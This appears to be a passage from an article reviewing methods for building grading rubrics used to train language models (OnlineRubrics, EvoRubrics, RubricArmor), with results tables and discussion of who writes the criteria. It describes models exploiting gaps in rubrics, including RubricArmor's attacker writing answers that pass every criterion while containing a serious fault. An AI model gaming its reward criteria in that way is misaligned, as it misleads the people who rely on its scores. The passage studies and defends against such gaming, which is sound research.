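| Source of the reward | Win rate against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench score |
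|---|---|---|
| Reward model, trained on the original model's answers | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Reward model, trained on a stronger model's answers as well | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| First rubric | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Refined rubric | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The refined rubrics clearly did better than the reward models, but the first rubrics did not. How a rubric is written therefore seems to matter more than simply having one. The refined rubrics also drew on answers from 16 leading models, a richer source than either reward model had.

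This experiment doesn't settle which method over-optimises sooner. Even with equal settings, one kind of reward may push a model much further in the same number of steps. The researchers report only final scores for the reward models, so one of them may have peaked earlier and already declined.

### Adding criteria as the model changes

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) introduces OnlineRubrics, a method that keeps updating a rubric as training exposes its gaps. At each training step, a language model compares eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the current model and one from an earlier version. It turns the differences into new criteria, removes duplicates and adds about eight criteria to the human-written rubric. In the citation example, if recent drafts contained far more irrelevant sources than earlier ones, it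 could add a criterion against them. The paper reports improvements of up to 8% over training with fixed rubrics.

They support the idea with a bound on how far an incomplete rubric can mislead training:

‖g_true − g_rubric‖ ≤ √(E‖∇ log π‖²) · ‖w_missing‖₁

The left side is the difference between the update the model should receive and the one it gets. On the right, the root measures how strongly the model's probabilities respond to changes in its parameters, and the last term is the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a missing criterion lowers the bound. But the bound assumes that every criterion in the rubric is correct and has the right weight, so it doesn't cover a rubric to which the language model has added a criterion the expert would reject.

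*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a rubric writer together with the model whose answers the rubrics are used to score. At each step, the answering model writes several answers and the rubric writer writes several rubrics. The rubric writer gets a higher reward when its rubric spreads the answers' scores widely, covers varied topics, resembles an existing trusted rubric, and helps the answering model revise its answers. As the answers improve, the rubric writer has to find finer differences between them.

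A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way earned 36.6% of the available points on difficult HealthBench cases, compared with 27.8% when trained on fixed rubrics. OnlineRubrics reached only 8.0% with the same model but 37.7% with an 8-billion-parameter one. With results this erratic and only one run per method, it is hard to say which repair works best.

The researchers also removed the trusted rubric, leaving the two models to train each other. The score on difficult HealthBench cases was still 34.0%, but the score on a different set of medical questions fell to 41.7%, below the untrained model's 56.0%. A criterion can produce a wide spread of scores without being useful, since counting semicolons could separate the drafts just as well as checking their methods. Ding and colleagues warn that the two models may reinforce each other's biases, and Shan and Shao describe a similar risk of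 feedback loops in which the criteria drift.

*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for gaps in the rubric before training starts. An attacker model writes an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious fault. In one example, an answer that names Paris as the capital of France but puts it in Asia gets full marks under the original rubric. If a second model confirms the fault, a third revises the rubric, and a fourth checks that the revision catches the fault without damaging the other criteria. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

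These rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that the same model wrote in one attempt. Asking the attacker only to describe possible faults, without writing an answer, gave 71.7%, so most of the gain came from the concrete examples. When the researchers trained three models on several kinds of rubric, RubricArmor's gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. They didn't track quality over a long training run, so it is unclear how much the method delays over-optimisation. The attacker can also miss a trick that the model being trained later finds by trying thousands of answers.

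### Whose criteria are they?

In the two datasets behind OnlineRubrics, people wrote an average of 10.4 and 18.0 criteria per request. OnlineRubrics adds about eight more, so a language model wrote roughly 43% and 31% of the final criteria and chose their weights.

The supervisor would surely accept some of these additions, such as a rule against irrelevant sources. But comparing two drafts shows only how they differ, not which one the supervisor prefers. If one draft opens with a personal story, a model might add a criterion rewarding this, since many writing guides recommend a lively opening. The reviewer in *Exposía*, though, found such an opening too informal. In RubricArmor, a model decides what counts as a serious fault, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that its mistakes can end up in the rubric.

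The rubrics that Li and colleagues learned from experts' own texts have a similar weakness, since a model had to guess which differences mattered.

The department could show the attacker's drafts to the supervisor before changing the rubric. If the supervisor agrees that a fault is serious, an expert's judgement supports the new criterion, even though a model suggested it. If the supervisor likes the draft, the department avoids training a model to remove something the supervisor wanted.
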